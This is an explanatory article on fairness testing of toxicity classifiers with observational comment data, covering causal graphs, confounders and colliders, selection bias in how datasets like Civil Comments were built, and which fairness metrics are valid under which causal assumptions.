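# Selection bias, causal graphs and adjustment sets in fairness tests on observational text data

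## Fairness tests on collected text, and the causal graphs behind them

A toxicity filter is a classifier that predicts whether readers would judge a comment toxic, meaning roughly rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. News sites and social platforms use such filters to hide comments or to queue them for a human moderator. A fairness test checks whether the filter treats comments differently according to a social group. Many such tests use observational text data, which consists of comments that people wrote for their own purposes and someone later collected, rather than sentences that researchers compose for a test. This makes the tests cheap and realistic, but also hard to interpret because nobody controlled which comments were included or how else they differed.

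A fairness test typically produces a table of error rates by group. A filter errs when it flags a harmless comment (a false positive) or lets a toxic one through (a false negative). In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as classifiers of hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. They used HateCheck, a suite of short English statements about seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. They then restricted the comparison to sentences that HateCheck repeats for all seven groups with only the group's name changed. The table gives some of the results as excess error, which is a group's error rate minus the average rate of the other six groups on the same sentences, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

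| Model | Group | Excess false negatives | Excess false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Women | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Women | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Black people | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.1) | +3.6 (0.2 to 7.8) |
| Hy4 Preview | Women | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| Hy4 Preview | Immigrants | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

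Raw error rates don't distinguish gaps caused by the makeup of the test suite from gaps caused by the identity word itself. GLM's gap for Black people comes largely from the suite. Eight of the model's 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility and which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences that are identical except for the identity word, the gap shrinks to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval that nearly reaches zero. Hy4 Preview's gap for women comes from the identity word, because the model misses hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups.

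The gap may have other causes. The labels could be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs rate anti-Black language as toxic less often and African American English as toxic more often. A filter that classified such comments correctly would look worse when measured against those annotators' labels. The gap could also be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard metrics frequently report violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and 13 false positives is not many. Finally, the collectors may have picked up toxic comments about one group more readily than about another.

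Wang and Song could separate the effect of the identity word from the mix of sentences because their sentences are artificial. A collected comment has no matching version about another group. An analyst can instead use a causal graph to write down how the comments, labels and groups came to be connected, and work out from it which comparisons are informative.

### Mention, target and author

Researchers use "fairness to a group" in three senses. The identity attribute, A, can be the group a comment mentions, the group it attacks, or the group its author belongs to.

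Civil Comments, one of the most widely used datasets, holds about two million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten annotators rated the toxicity of each comment, and for 450,000 comments annotators also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" The answers record only which groups a comment mentions, and as *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out, the comment's toxicity may be directed at someone else. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, forms eight groups by mention from this dataset and scores a filter on the one where it performs worst. Groups defined this way also overlap. In a related test set, *Your fairness may vary* (2021) counts 40% of the texts about men as texts about women too.

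The usual complaint in a test by mention is over-flagging. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 others, such as "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) had already measured over-flagging in an early version of Perspective and found that a later version reduced but did not eliminate it.

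A test that groups comments by target mostly measures how well a classifier protects each group from attack. Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you", with the explanation that it expressed personal dislike of a specific individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A comment can also mention groups it doesn't attack. For example, one that praises Christian families in order to sneer at Muslim families mentions both groups but targets only Muslims.

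The way a comment is written may be the only sign of its author's group. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared posts in African American English with posts in Standard American English and found more false positives for African American English at every flagging threshold except the extremes. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an audit in which several language models rated the African American English version of the same content as more toxic. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave favourable portrayals when a prompt named the race, but negative ones when only dialect hinted at it. Results for comments that mention a group therefore do not carry over to comments written by its members, and a filter could pass one test and fail the other for the same group.

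Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A slur that a member of the group uses affectionately falls under both clauses.

The choice of attribute matters for any causal argument because attributes enter a comment's history at different points. An author belongs to a dialect community before writing the comment. The author also chooses whom to write about, but the article under discussion often partly determines that choice.

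### Four criteria of fairness

X is the text of a comment, f(X) is the filter's output (1 if it flags the comment, 0 if not), Y is the recorded label (1 if toxic, 0 if not), and A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, state four criteria in these terms.

Demographic parity holds when the filter flags the same share of comments in both groups:

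P(f(X) = 1 | A = 0) = P(f(X) = 1 | A = 1), or in short f(X) ⊥ A

The sign ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Equalized odds, also known as separation, is the same condition among comments with the same label, so that both groups have equal rates of each kind of error:

P(f(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(f(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, or f(X) ⊥ A | Y

Calibration across groups, or sufficiency, starts from the prediction. Among comments with the same output p, the share that is really toxic must be equal:

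P(Y = 1 | A = 0, f(X) = p) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, f(X) = p) for every p, or Y ⊥ A | f(X)

Some invented numbers show how these pull apart. Suppose 1,000 comments mention each group.

| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 300 | 100 |
| Toxic comments that the filter flags | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless comments that the filter flags | 70 | 90 |
| All comments that the filter flags | 310 | 170 |

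The filter catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails because the filter flags 31% of comments from the first group and 17% from the second. Calibration also fails because a flag is correct 77% of the time for the first group and 47% for the second. Anthis and Veitch cite well-known theorems showing that these criteria are mutually exclusive except in unusual cases, such as a perfect classifier, a random one, or equal rates of toxicity in the groups.

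Parity alone is a weak standard. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) lists results for 56 older language models on 2,000 Civil Comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people. OPT-66B has a parity gap of only 0.2 points, but its accuracy is 29.5% and 29.4% of the comments are toxic, so it very probably labeled nearly everything toxic. Equalized odds compares the groups on the errors that cause harm. *Your fairness may vary* describes these harms as censorship when a filter flags harmless text and a sense of threat when it misses toxic text. Equalized odds also allows the groups' flagging rates to differ when their shares of toxic labels differ.

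Counterfactual fairness is a condition on single comments. The prediction would have been the same had the identity attribute been different:

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every comment and every pair of values a and a′

Here X(a) is the text as it would have read if A had been a. The term comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) generalises the idea, under the name counterfactual invariance, to any property that should not influence a prediction.

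The three group criteria use only A, Y and f(X). Once annotators have recorded A and Y, every collected comment supplies all three values, and an analyst only has to count and divide. The resulting rates describe the comments in the dataset, which may not resemble the comments that people write. Counterfactual fairness involves X(a′), a comment that nobody wrote, and it is often unclear what that comment would be. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant named Bob and ask whether the White Bob he is compared with should have White parents, or White grandparents too, and which neighbourhood he should live in. Feder, Keith and colleagues describe a similar problem for text in their 2022 survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, using the example of rewriting a text from American into British English. "Colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" becomes "parliament"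 depends on whether one thinks that a writer's country affects the subject as well as the spelling.

Analysts cannot automatically substitute a criterion they can compute, such as demographic parity, for counterfactual fairness, which they cannot compute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that neither criterion implies the other in general. Which group criterion, if any, carries information about counterfactual fairness depends on the causal graph.

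An observational test compares predictions across existing comments, while a perturbation test changes the identity attribute in a text, say from "Being gay is great" to "Being straight is great", and checks whether the prediction changes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran both on five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They note that comparing error rates by group assumes that the labels are right and that the comments about each group come from the same distribution, so that no group has more than its share of borderline cases. Swapping words avoids both assumptions but assumes instead that the two versions convey the same meaning and that the identity word does not interact with its surroundings. The two tests can disagree. Google's service had extreme false positive rates for some groups, and Hartmann and colleagues expected the swaps to reveal a strong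 bias against Muslims, but the swaps did not. The researchers suspect that other words in the same comments caused the errors. Real comments about two groups differ in much more than one word, which limits what passing a swap test can prove.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of which variables directly affect which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from topic to tone means that topic may influence tone. The arrows never form a loop. In the convention that Feder and colleagues use, an arrow allows for a direct effect that may be zero, while a missing arrow rules one out, so omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one.

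A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It carries statistical association if it is open and none if it is blocked. Whether it is open depends on what is in the middle of the path and on whether the analyst holds that variable fixed, for instance by comparing only comments that have the same value of it.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. News of a bombing may bring in more comments that mention Muslims and also more angry comments, so mention and toxicity are correlated even if neither influences the other. The path mention ← news story → toxicity is open, and comparing comments under the same story blocks it.

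Confounders can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, show this for a system that fires teachers, and the same numbers can be applied to a comment filter. Suppose two forums of equal size, sport and politics, where every comment mentions either group R or group S. Group R accounts for 80% of the comments in sport and 20% in politics. In sport the filter flags 1% of R comments and 2% of S comments; in politics it flags 25% of R comments and 6.75% of S comments. Overall it flags 5.8% for each group, so demographic parity holds. If the two forums are given equal weight for both groups, the rates become 13% for R and 4.4% for S. The filter flags R comments far more often than S comments in the politics forum, but the overall rates hide this because only 20% of R comments appear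 there.

A mediator is a step on the way from cause to effect. For example, an author's dialect shapes the wording of a comment, and the wording shapes the score (dialect → wording → score). Holding the wording fixed blocks this path, just as holding a confounder fixed blocks the path through it, but this path is part of the filter's effect on speakers of the dialect. An analyst who compares only comments with matching grammar will find little unfairness because the matching has removed it.

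A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it blocks the path between them unless it is held fixed. Suppose readers report a comment if it is toxic or if it mentions a group they dislike. The path mention → report ← toxicity is blocked across all comments, but looking only at reported comments opens it. Of 1,000 comments, let 100 mention the group, 100 be toxic and 10 be both, as expected if mention and toxicity were unrelated. Readers report the 190 that mention the group, are toxic or both. Among these, 10% of the comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 100% of those that don't. A dataset of only reported comments holds this collider fixed before any analysis begins, which is how selection can distort a fairness test.

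The computer scientist Judea Pearl's d-separation rule combines these patterns. A confounder or mediator blocks a path when the analyst holds it fixed. A collider blocks a path unless the analyst holds fixed the collider or something it affects. One such variable is enough to block a path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that the two are independent given whatever the analyst holds fixed.

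Consider a test by mention in which the topic of an article influences both whom a comment mentions and how harsh it is. Three paths run from mention to score:

- mention → group's name in the text → score
- mention ← topic → harshness → score
- mention → report ← harshness → score

The test is meant to measure the path through the group's name. With nothing fixed, the path through topic is also open and biases the comparison, while the path through reports is blocked. Fixing topic leaves only the path of interest open, but fixing reports as well would open the path that was blocked. Topic alone is therefore an adjustment set, meaning the variables that an analyst holds fixed in order to read the remaining link between A and f(X) as causal. The exact conditions for a valid set are more involved, but this example shows that adding every available control is a bad rule.

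D-separation shows which independences in the data a causal graph implies. Inferring a missing effect from an independence in the data also requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. Anthis and Veitch make this assumption because a filter could otherwise meet a group criterion by coincidence, as in the two forums above, with 5.8% on both sides. Ferrara describes another case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another until the totals match. Near-cancellation, unlike exact cancellation, doesn't require hand-picked numbers, and a few hundred comments per group would be too few to tell them apart.

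### One node for a whole comment

In a table of loan applicants, income, age and address are separate columns, so each can have its own node and arrows in a causal graph. A comment has a single column, the text, and its topic, tone, severity, dialect and identity words are mostly not recorded separately. Drawing the text as a single node X is correct but nearly useless. The text is the filter's only input, so every causal path from A to f(X) passes through X, and holding X fixed blocks them all. Any deterministic filter would pass a test that adjusted for the full text, because it gives identical comments the same score.

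The text node therefore has to be split. Veitch and colleagues judge that listing every latent variable inside a text would be "a herculean task", so they sort the text by causal role. One part is not affected by A, another has no effect on the label Y, and the remainder is affected by A and affects Y. In a test by mention, an obscenity unrelated to the group belongs to the first part. The plain name of the group responds to A but should not affect the label. A slur specific to that group responds to A and also affects the label, which is one reason reclaimed slurs cause so much trouble in error tables.

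In theory, this division works without naming the parts, but an analyst who wants to hold one part fixed has to measure it, and the obvious measures are crude. For example, counting offensive words is a poor guide to what a filter reacts to. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained none. More elaborate summaries of a text can capture too much. Feder and colleagues warn that posts may contain phrases that almost reveal the gender icon the writer chose, so a summary meant to capture the topic could also capture the group.

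The causal role of a latent variable can also depend on the attribute being tested, so whether to adjust for tone depends on the test, even if tone is measured perfectly. In a test by author, tone may be a mediator if speakers of a dialect phrase disagreement more directly and the filter penalises directness. Adjusting for tone then removes part of the effect under test. In a test by mention, tone may be associated with the group because of the article that started the discussion. Adjusting for tone then removes an association that the group's name did not cause.

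## How comments enter a dataset, and the association that selection creates

Whether a comment enters a dataset can depend on whether readers report it, a moderator deletes it, or a researcher finds it by searching for a slur. If these steps make some combinations of group and toxicity more likely to be included than others, group and toxicity will be associated differently in the dataset than among all the comments that people wrote.

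### What counts as selection bias

Let S = 1 for a comment that enters the dataset and S = 0 for one that does not. Every rate an analyst computes is a rate among comments with S = 1. Selection bias is the difference between such a rate and the same rate in the population of interest, where the difference comes from the way comments got in. For the toxic share of comments about group a, it is

P(Y = 1 | A = a, S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = a)

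Chance also produces differences, but they shrink as the dataset grows. A skewed selection rule produces as much bias in a million comments as in a thousand. This bias matters most for a fairness test when it affects the groups unequally, so that A and Y are associated in the dataset even though they are independent in the population.

"Bias" is used here in the purely statistical sense of *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023), where an estimate is biased if it differs from the true value on average. The paper reserves "discrimination" for unjust treatment. A filter can therefore discriminate even when the test of it has no selection bias, and selection bias can make a filter that treats everyone alike appear to discriminate.

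The definition also depends on the population, which the analyst has to name. Comments in a moderation queue are a skewed sample of everything readers write, but they are the right population for a filter that will only sort that queue. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead use an imaginary corpus whose writers had no stereotypes. They treat the association between "CEO" and men in training text as the result of selection from that corpus, so prejudice itself counts as a form of selection. For a toxicity filter, the useful population is usually the comments it will classify, including prejudiced ones.

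Suppose 40% of the comments targeting a minority in a dataset are labeled "toxic", compared with 18% of the other comments. Selection is one of several possible explanations for the difference.

| Explanation | Graph | What would remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | target → S ← toxicity | Collecting every comment, or a random sample |
| Confounding | target ← news story → toxicity | Comparing comments under the same story |
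| Biased labelling | target → label, bypassing the comment's actual toxicity | Relabelling by unbiased annotators |
| Real difference | target → toxicity → label | Nothing, since people write more toxic comments about this group |

Confounding overlaps with a real difference because in both cases comments about the group really are toxic more often. Under confounding, however, the choice of target doesn't cause the toxicity. Both gaps would remain if the analyst had every comment ever written, but a gap from selection alone would disappear.

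A disparity often has several possible explanations. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, found that African American tweets in a public Twitter dataset were up to 3.7 times more likely than others to be labeled "abusive". The attribute here is the author's group. Annotators who misread the dialect could produce this ratio. It could also come from the sampling, because the people who built the dataset deliberately added tweets that were likely to be abusive, or from a real difference in how often the groups swear.

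### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 comments, 2,000 target a minority. A comment can target a group without being toxic, for instance by criticising it politely. The toxicity rate is 10% both among the comments that target the minority and among the rest. A collector includes 10% of the non-toxic comments whatever their target, 60% of the toxic comments that target the minority, and 20% of the other toxic comments.

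| | Target a minority | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments written | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Toxic | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Non-toxic | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Toxic and collected | 120 | 160 |
| Non-toxic and collected | 180 | 720 |
| All collected | 300 | 880 |
| Toxic share of collected comments | 40% | 18% |

Target and toxicity are unrelated among the 10,000 comments but clearly related among the 1,180 in the dataset. Selection creates this association without any labelling errors or the influence of a news story. In the dataset, even a filter that flagged exactly the toxic comments would flag 40% of one group and 18% of the other.

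The gap appears because S is a common effect of target and toxicity, and the dataset holds it fixed at 1. Let s₁ and s₀ be the rates at which the collector picks up a group's toxic and non-toxic comments. The group's toxic share in the dataset is then

0.1 × s₁ / (0.1 × s₁ + 0.9 × s₀)

Among collected comments, the toxic share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%, for those that target the minority and 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.09), or 18%, for the others. A comment's target is unrelated to its toxicity in the population, but the two are associated in the dataset because toxic comments were more likely to be collected if they targeted the minority.

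The same arithmetic is simpler in odds, meaning the number of toxic comments for each non-toxic one. Both groups start at 1 to 9. Collection multiplies the odds by s₁/s₀, which is 6 for the minority and 2 for the others, so the minority's odds end up three times as high. The association comes from the difference between 6 and 2. If the collector had picked up 20% of toxic comments in both groups, both would be 18% toxic, which is above the true 10% but equal. There would also be no association if the collector had taken comments about the minority at three times the usual rate whether or not they were toxic (60% of toxic and 30% of non-toxic comments, against 20% and 10% for the others). Target and toxicity can therefore both affect S without being associated among the selected comments.

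Selection can also create an association in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example of reported comments, where comments about the disliked group appeared less toxic than the rest. The classic case, which Li and colleagues retell, is Berkson's paradox of 1946, in which two unrelated diseases look correlated in hospital records because the records include only people who had a symptom of at least one of them.

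Selection can hide a real difference. Suppose 75 of 300 comments targeting a minority (25%) are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments, and the platform deletes 50 of those 75 and nothing else. The archive then holds 25 toxic comments among the remaining 250 that target the minority, also 10%, and an analyst would conclude that the minority attracts no more abuse than anyone else.

### Routes into a dataset

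The rates of 60% and 20% are invented, but several ordinary practices could produce something like them.

Some datasets consist of comments that readers reported. The graph is target → report ← toxicity, and report → S. Rates like those in the example would fit a site where volunteers watch for abuse of a minority and report it promptly. On a site where most readers are hostile to that minority, such abuse might draw fewer reports than other abuse, and the gap would reverse. The graph is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot infer the direction of the bias from it.

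Moderation queues often include a filter that scores every comment and sends the high-scoring ones to a person, which gives toxicity → score → queue → S. If the filter also reacts to the names of groups, this adds a second arrow, mention → score, and harmless comments about those groups fill the queue. That lowers the toxic share of queued comments that mention those groups, the opposite of what happens in the table. Researchers have built datasets in much the same way. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a hate speech detection contest whose organisers wanted to depend less on hand-made word lists. They trained a deliberately weak classifier, ran it on 35,000 tweets and took as candidates the roughly 2,600 it marked as potentially hateful. The biases of a weak classifier are much harder for a later analyst to inspect than the groups covered by a word list.

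Keyword search is still the most common way to collect comments, largely because of cost. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) puts the share of hateful tweets below 3%, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. One project it reviews covered racism, Islamophobia, homophobia, anti-semitism and sexism with a list of ten hate words. The graph is target → slur ← toxicity, with slur → S (selection). This method almost inevitably collects comments about different groups at different rates, because some groups have well-known slurs and others don't. It also misses contemptuous comments in polite words.

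Keyword searches also bring in harmless text. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three Twitter datasets and finds that those relying more on keywords contain less real abuse relative to merely offensive posts. Much of the text found by searching for swear words contains swearing but no abuse. Searching for a slur that a group has reclaimed would also bring in friendly uses, so keyword searches can lower a minority's toxic share as well as raise it.

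The HASOC overview mentions projects that search for people instead of words. They identify users who often post hate and then collect everything on their timelines. Here the author's hostility affects the target, the toxicity and S. The resulting dataset over-represents a small set of people and their most frequent targets.

Enrichment for identity terms means adding comments that name a group so that each group has enough to analyse. If inclusion depends only on the mention (mention → S), enrichment changes the groups' sizes but not the toxic share within each group, so a test that groups comments by mention remains usable. A test that groups them by target is less reliable, because the enriched set will miss attacks that use a nickname or an insinuation instead of an identity term.

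Platform deletion selects comments by removing them, so the dataset holds only those that survived. In the graph, target → deletion ← toxicity, and deletion → S. Deletion happens before researchers collect the data and usually leaves no trace in it. The clearest way to observe it is to obtain the deleted comments. For Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*, the New York Times supplied every comment posted to its site over several years, including those its moderators had rejected. An analyst with such records could label a sample of rejected and published comments and estimate how often moderators removed toxic comments about each group, which is not possible with published comments alone.

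### What studies of sampling have measured

Researchers have measured how sampling affects abusive-language data since at least 2019, but they have mostly not measured the effect that matters for a fairness test. The best-established result is that targeted sampling raises the overall share of abuse. All three datasets in *Hidden behind the obvious* contain far more offensive or abusive posts than social media in general. The excess is smaller in the dataset that combines random sampling with extra abusive posts and in the dataset collected with search terms that are not themselves offensive.

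Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that classifiers' scores on popular datasets fell sharply in more realistic settings that reduced the bias in the data. The problem was most noticeable in datasets built by focused sampling, and worse where more of the abuse was implicit. This is probably because implicit abuse contains few telltale words, so a classifier trained on it relies on whatever else the sampling made common, such as a topic. For example, a classifier trained on comments found by searching for quarrels about sport can treat sport as a sign of abuse.

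Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, measured selection bias in eleven hate speech collections. They automatically extracted the collections' main topics and calculated how close in meaning those topics were to the search words commonly used to build such collections. Because the method uses no toxicity labels, it works across languages and labelling schemes, but it cannot show whether toxic comments about one group were easier to find than those about another.

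The source of the text may also matter more than the sampling method. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) cites work in which the source had the larger effect on how well a classifier generalized to other datasets.

The studies closest to fairness infer the role of selection from its possible effects. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained classifiers on several Twitter datasets and found that they flagged tweets in language associated with Black authors more often than those in language associated with White authors. It suggests that some classifiers may have flagged so many tweets because abusive language was over-sampled in their training data. But the disparity tended to persist among tweets containing the same keyword. In one such comparison, a classifier was 2.7 times more likely to call the Black-aligned tweets hate speech.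 So a surplus of particular words in the data can't be the whole explanation, and labelling remains a strong candidate.

Measuring the association that selection creates would require four inclusion rates, for toxic and non-toxic comments in each of two groups. An analyst who had all four could also reweight the comments to match the population. A raised share of abuse gives at most the average effect of toxicity (Y) on selection (S), and a list of topics gives a hint about group (A).

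### How Civil Comments was built

The comments in Civil Comments come from a plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets. The company behind the plugin released the public comments as an open archive when it closed. Unlike with these Twitter datasets, no researcher searched for the comments by keyword. The archive has no user IDs, so a test that compares groups of authors has to guess each author's group from how the comments are written.

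The Civil Comments dataset was not selected by keyword, but it may still not be a random sample of what readers wrote. Coral's *Civil Comments*, from a guide to commenting software, explains that users judged the civility of comments before the comments reached the moderators' queue. If these judgements affected publication, the graph contains toxicity → peer rating → S, and possibly target → peer rating, since readers may forgive an insult to a group they dislike.

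It is unclear how much this filtered the archive. Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which describes the version that Jigsaw labelled, lists a field that marks each comment as approved or rejected. Its sample record is a cheerful compliment with a toxicity of zero, yet it is marked as rejected. So the data include at least some rejected comments, and this field alone is a poor guide to toxicity. The page's sections on data collection and annotation contain only the placeholder "More Information Needed". One can reasonably suspect that deletion skewed Civil Comments by group, but this remains an inference.

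The second stage of selection is better documented. All 1.8 million comments in Jigsaw's main release have toxicity labels, but the 450,000 that also have identity labels are not a random sample. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* explains that models trained on earlier rounds of identity labels preselected some of these comments so that annotators would see identity content often. This is enrichment, with the graph mention → model score → identity label. It would not change the toxic share among comments with or without a mention if the score depended only on the mention, but the score depends on the whole wording, so selection could change those shares.

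The same paper gives the toxic share for several groups, by mention:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% |

Comments that mention heterosexual people are nearly as toxic as those that mention gay people, which suggests that much of the excess over 8% comes from arguments about sexuality in general. This is confounding by topic, and it makes the last row a poor measure of how much abuse gay people receive. The 5.6-point difference between the last two rows is a fairer measure of the gap between the groups, and any of the four explanations could account for it. *Nuanced Metrics* lists the makeup of the user pool, the biases of the annotators and the sampling process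 as possible sources of bias in a toxicity model.

The first row is also a poor baseline, because it includes about 1.35 million comments that no annotator checked for identity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares each group with a background of comments treated as mentioning no identity, which make up 18,217 of the 20,000 in its test set. The group sizes suggest that this test set is a sample of the whole release. It has 506 comments about men, and a random draw from all 1.8 million would have about 493. If so, some 15,000 of the 20,000 never had identity labels, and most of the background consists of comments whose mentions are unknown, some of which must mention a group. The version of Civil Comments in the WILDS benchmark avoids this problem because each of its 450,000 comments has both toxicity and identity labels (*Gradient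 Matching for Domain Generalization*, 2021), but it has whatever skew the preselection introduced.

Comments may have had fewer than the ten annotators each mentioned earlier. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, report that most comments had four or six raters. The sample record on Hugging Face had four. They add that the human labels may be biased against some groups. A few raters who share a prejudice would produce the same kind of gap as a skewed sample.

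### How much the association affects measured fairness

An association in the training data, whatever its origin, can cause errors in the classifier. The developers of Perspective traced much of an early version's bias to identity words that appeared too often in toxic training comments, especially short ones. They added training comments to even out the proportions. According to *Nuanced Metrics*, the later version improved on short comments for most groups, but not for mentions of Black or Asian people, for whom the developers had added no non-toxic examples. That pattern is good evidence that the proportions affect the classifier's errors, but it doesn't show whether selection had skewed them.

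Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tried to compare selection bias with other sources of unfairness in three small language models (ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) trained on Civil Comments. By "selection bias" they mean the difference in toxic share between a marginalised and a non-marginalised group in the training data, which was 0.077 for religion, 0.053 for race and 0.027 for gender. Their measure differs from the quantity defined above. The worked example would score 0.22, but so would a complete record of a population in which the groups really differed by that much. The archive in which deletion had hidden a real difference would score zero.

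Their other two sources are representation bias, which is the stereotypes a model learned before it was trained on any toxicity data, and overamplification bias, which they measure as the difference in the number of comments about each group. They correlated each source with gaps in error rates between groups. For ALBERT, the correlation with the gap in false positives was 0.984 for selection and 0.988 for overamplification. For BERT, both were close to zero, and for RoBERTa, representation bias had the strongest correlation, at 0.972. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis conclude that overamplification matters most, but the correlations can't support that ranking. Each appears to be based on three points (gender, race and religion), and the selection and overamplification scores for those points are almost perfectly correlated with each other.

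Elsafoury and Katsigiannis's second experiment removed the biases in turn. To remove selection bias, they added slightly reworded toxic comments until about half the comments in every group were toxic. All three fairness measures improved in only two of nine combinations of model and attribute, and accuracy fell. To remove overamplification, they copied comments with the identity words swapped, so that each group appeared in the same sentences. This improved all three measures in six of the nine combinations. But swapping equalised the share of toxic comments across groups, so it also removed selection bias as they define it. The first remedy raised the toxic share to about 50%, while the second left it between 10% and 20%. They suggest that this difference explains the results, because the higher share made the models flag too many comments as toxic.

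One study's most useful result for fairness testing came from changing the test set while keeping the models the same. In the original test set, 27% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 20% for White people and 7% for Asian people. The study added copies of comments with the identity words swapped until all groups within an attribute, such as race or religion, had the same share of toxic comments, then measured the models again. Of 27 gaps between groups, 19 shrank and 8 grew. For RoBERTa, the gap between religious groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.03 to 0.16. Swapping words changes more than the toxic shares, so these shifts don't measure selection alone, but they show how far a fairness score can move when only the test comments change.

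## Which fairness metric is valid under which causal graph

A filter's fairness score can change when only the test comments change, so an analyst has to know which metric a fair filter would pass on those comments. In this section, a metric is valid under a causal graph if every counterfactually fair filter passes it under that graph. Failing a valid metric is therefore evidence that a filter is unfair, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is fair. Which metric is valid depends on how group and label came to be associated, and sometimes on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

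### Does the text cause the label?

If toxicity means the writer's intent, it causes the text, because a writer who sets out to insult someone chooses words to fit. Predicting the toxicity label from the text is then called anti-causal, since it infers a cause from its effect. If toxicity means a reader's verdict on the words, the text causes the label, and the same prediction is in the causal direction.

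*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) bases the causal direction on the order of events during data collection. The variable that came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the second from it. One of the paper's examples, classifying a writer's intent, is close to toxicity classification. The task is anti-causal if writers state their intent before they write, and causal if other people annotate the intent afterwards. Imagining an intervention gives the same answer. When readers label a comment, rewriting the comment may change their label, but editing the recorded label leaves the comment unchanged.

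Civil Comments is causal data under this rule because its raters read finished comments. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) assumes such a graph and applies its method to a comment toxicity dataset. In this graph, the writer's intent is a hidden common cause of the comment's features, and annotators judge the label from the complete text. A suite of composed test sentences is closer to anti-causal data because a researcher decides to write a hateful sentence before writing it.

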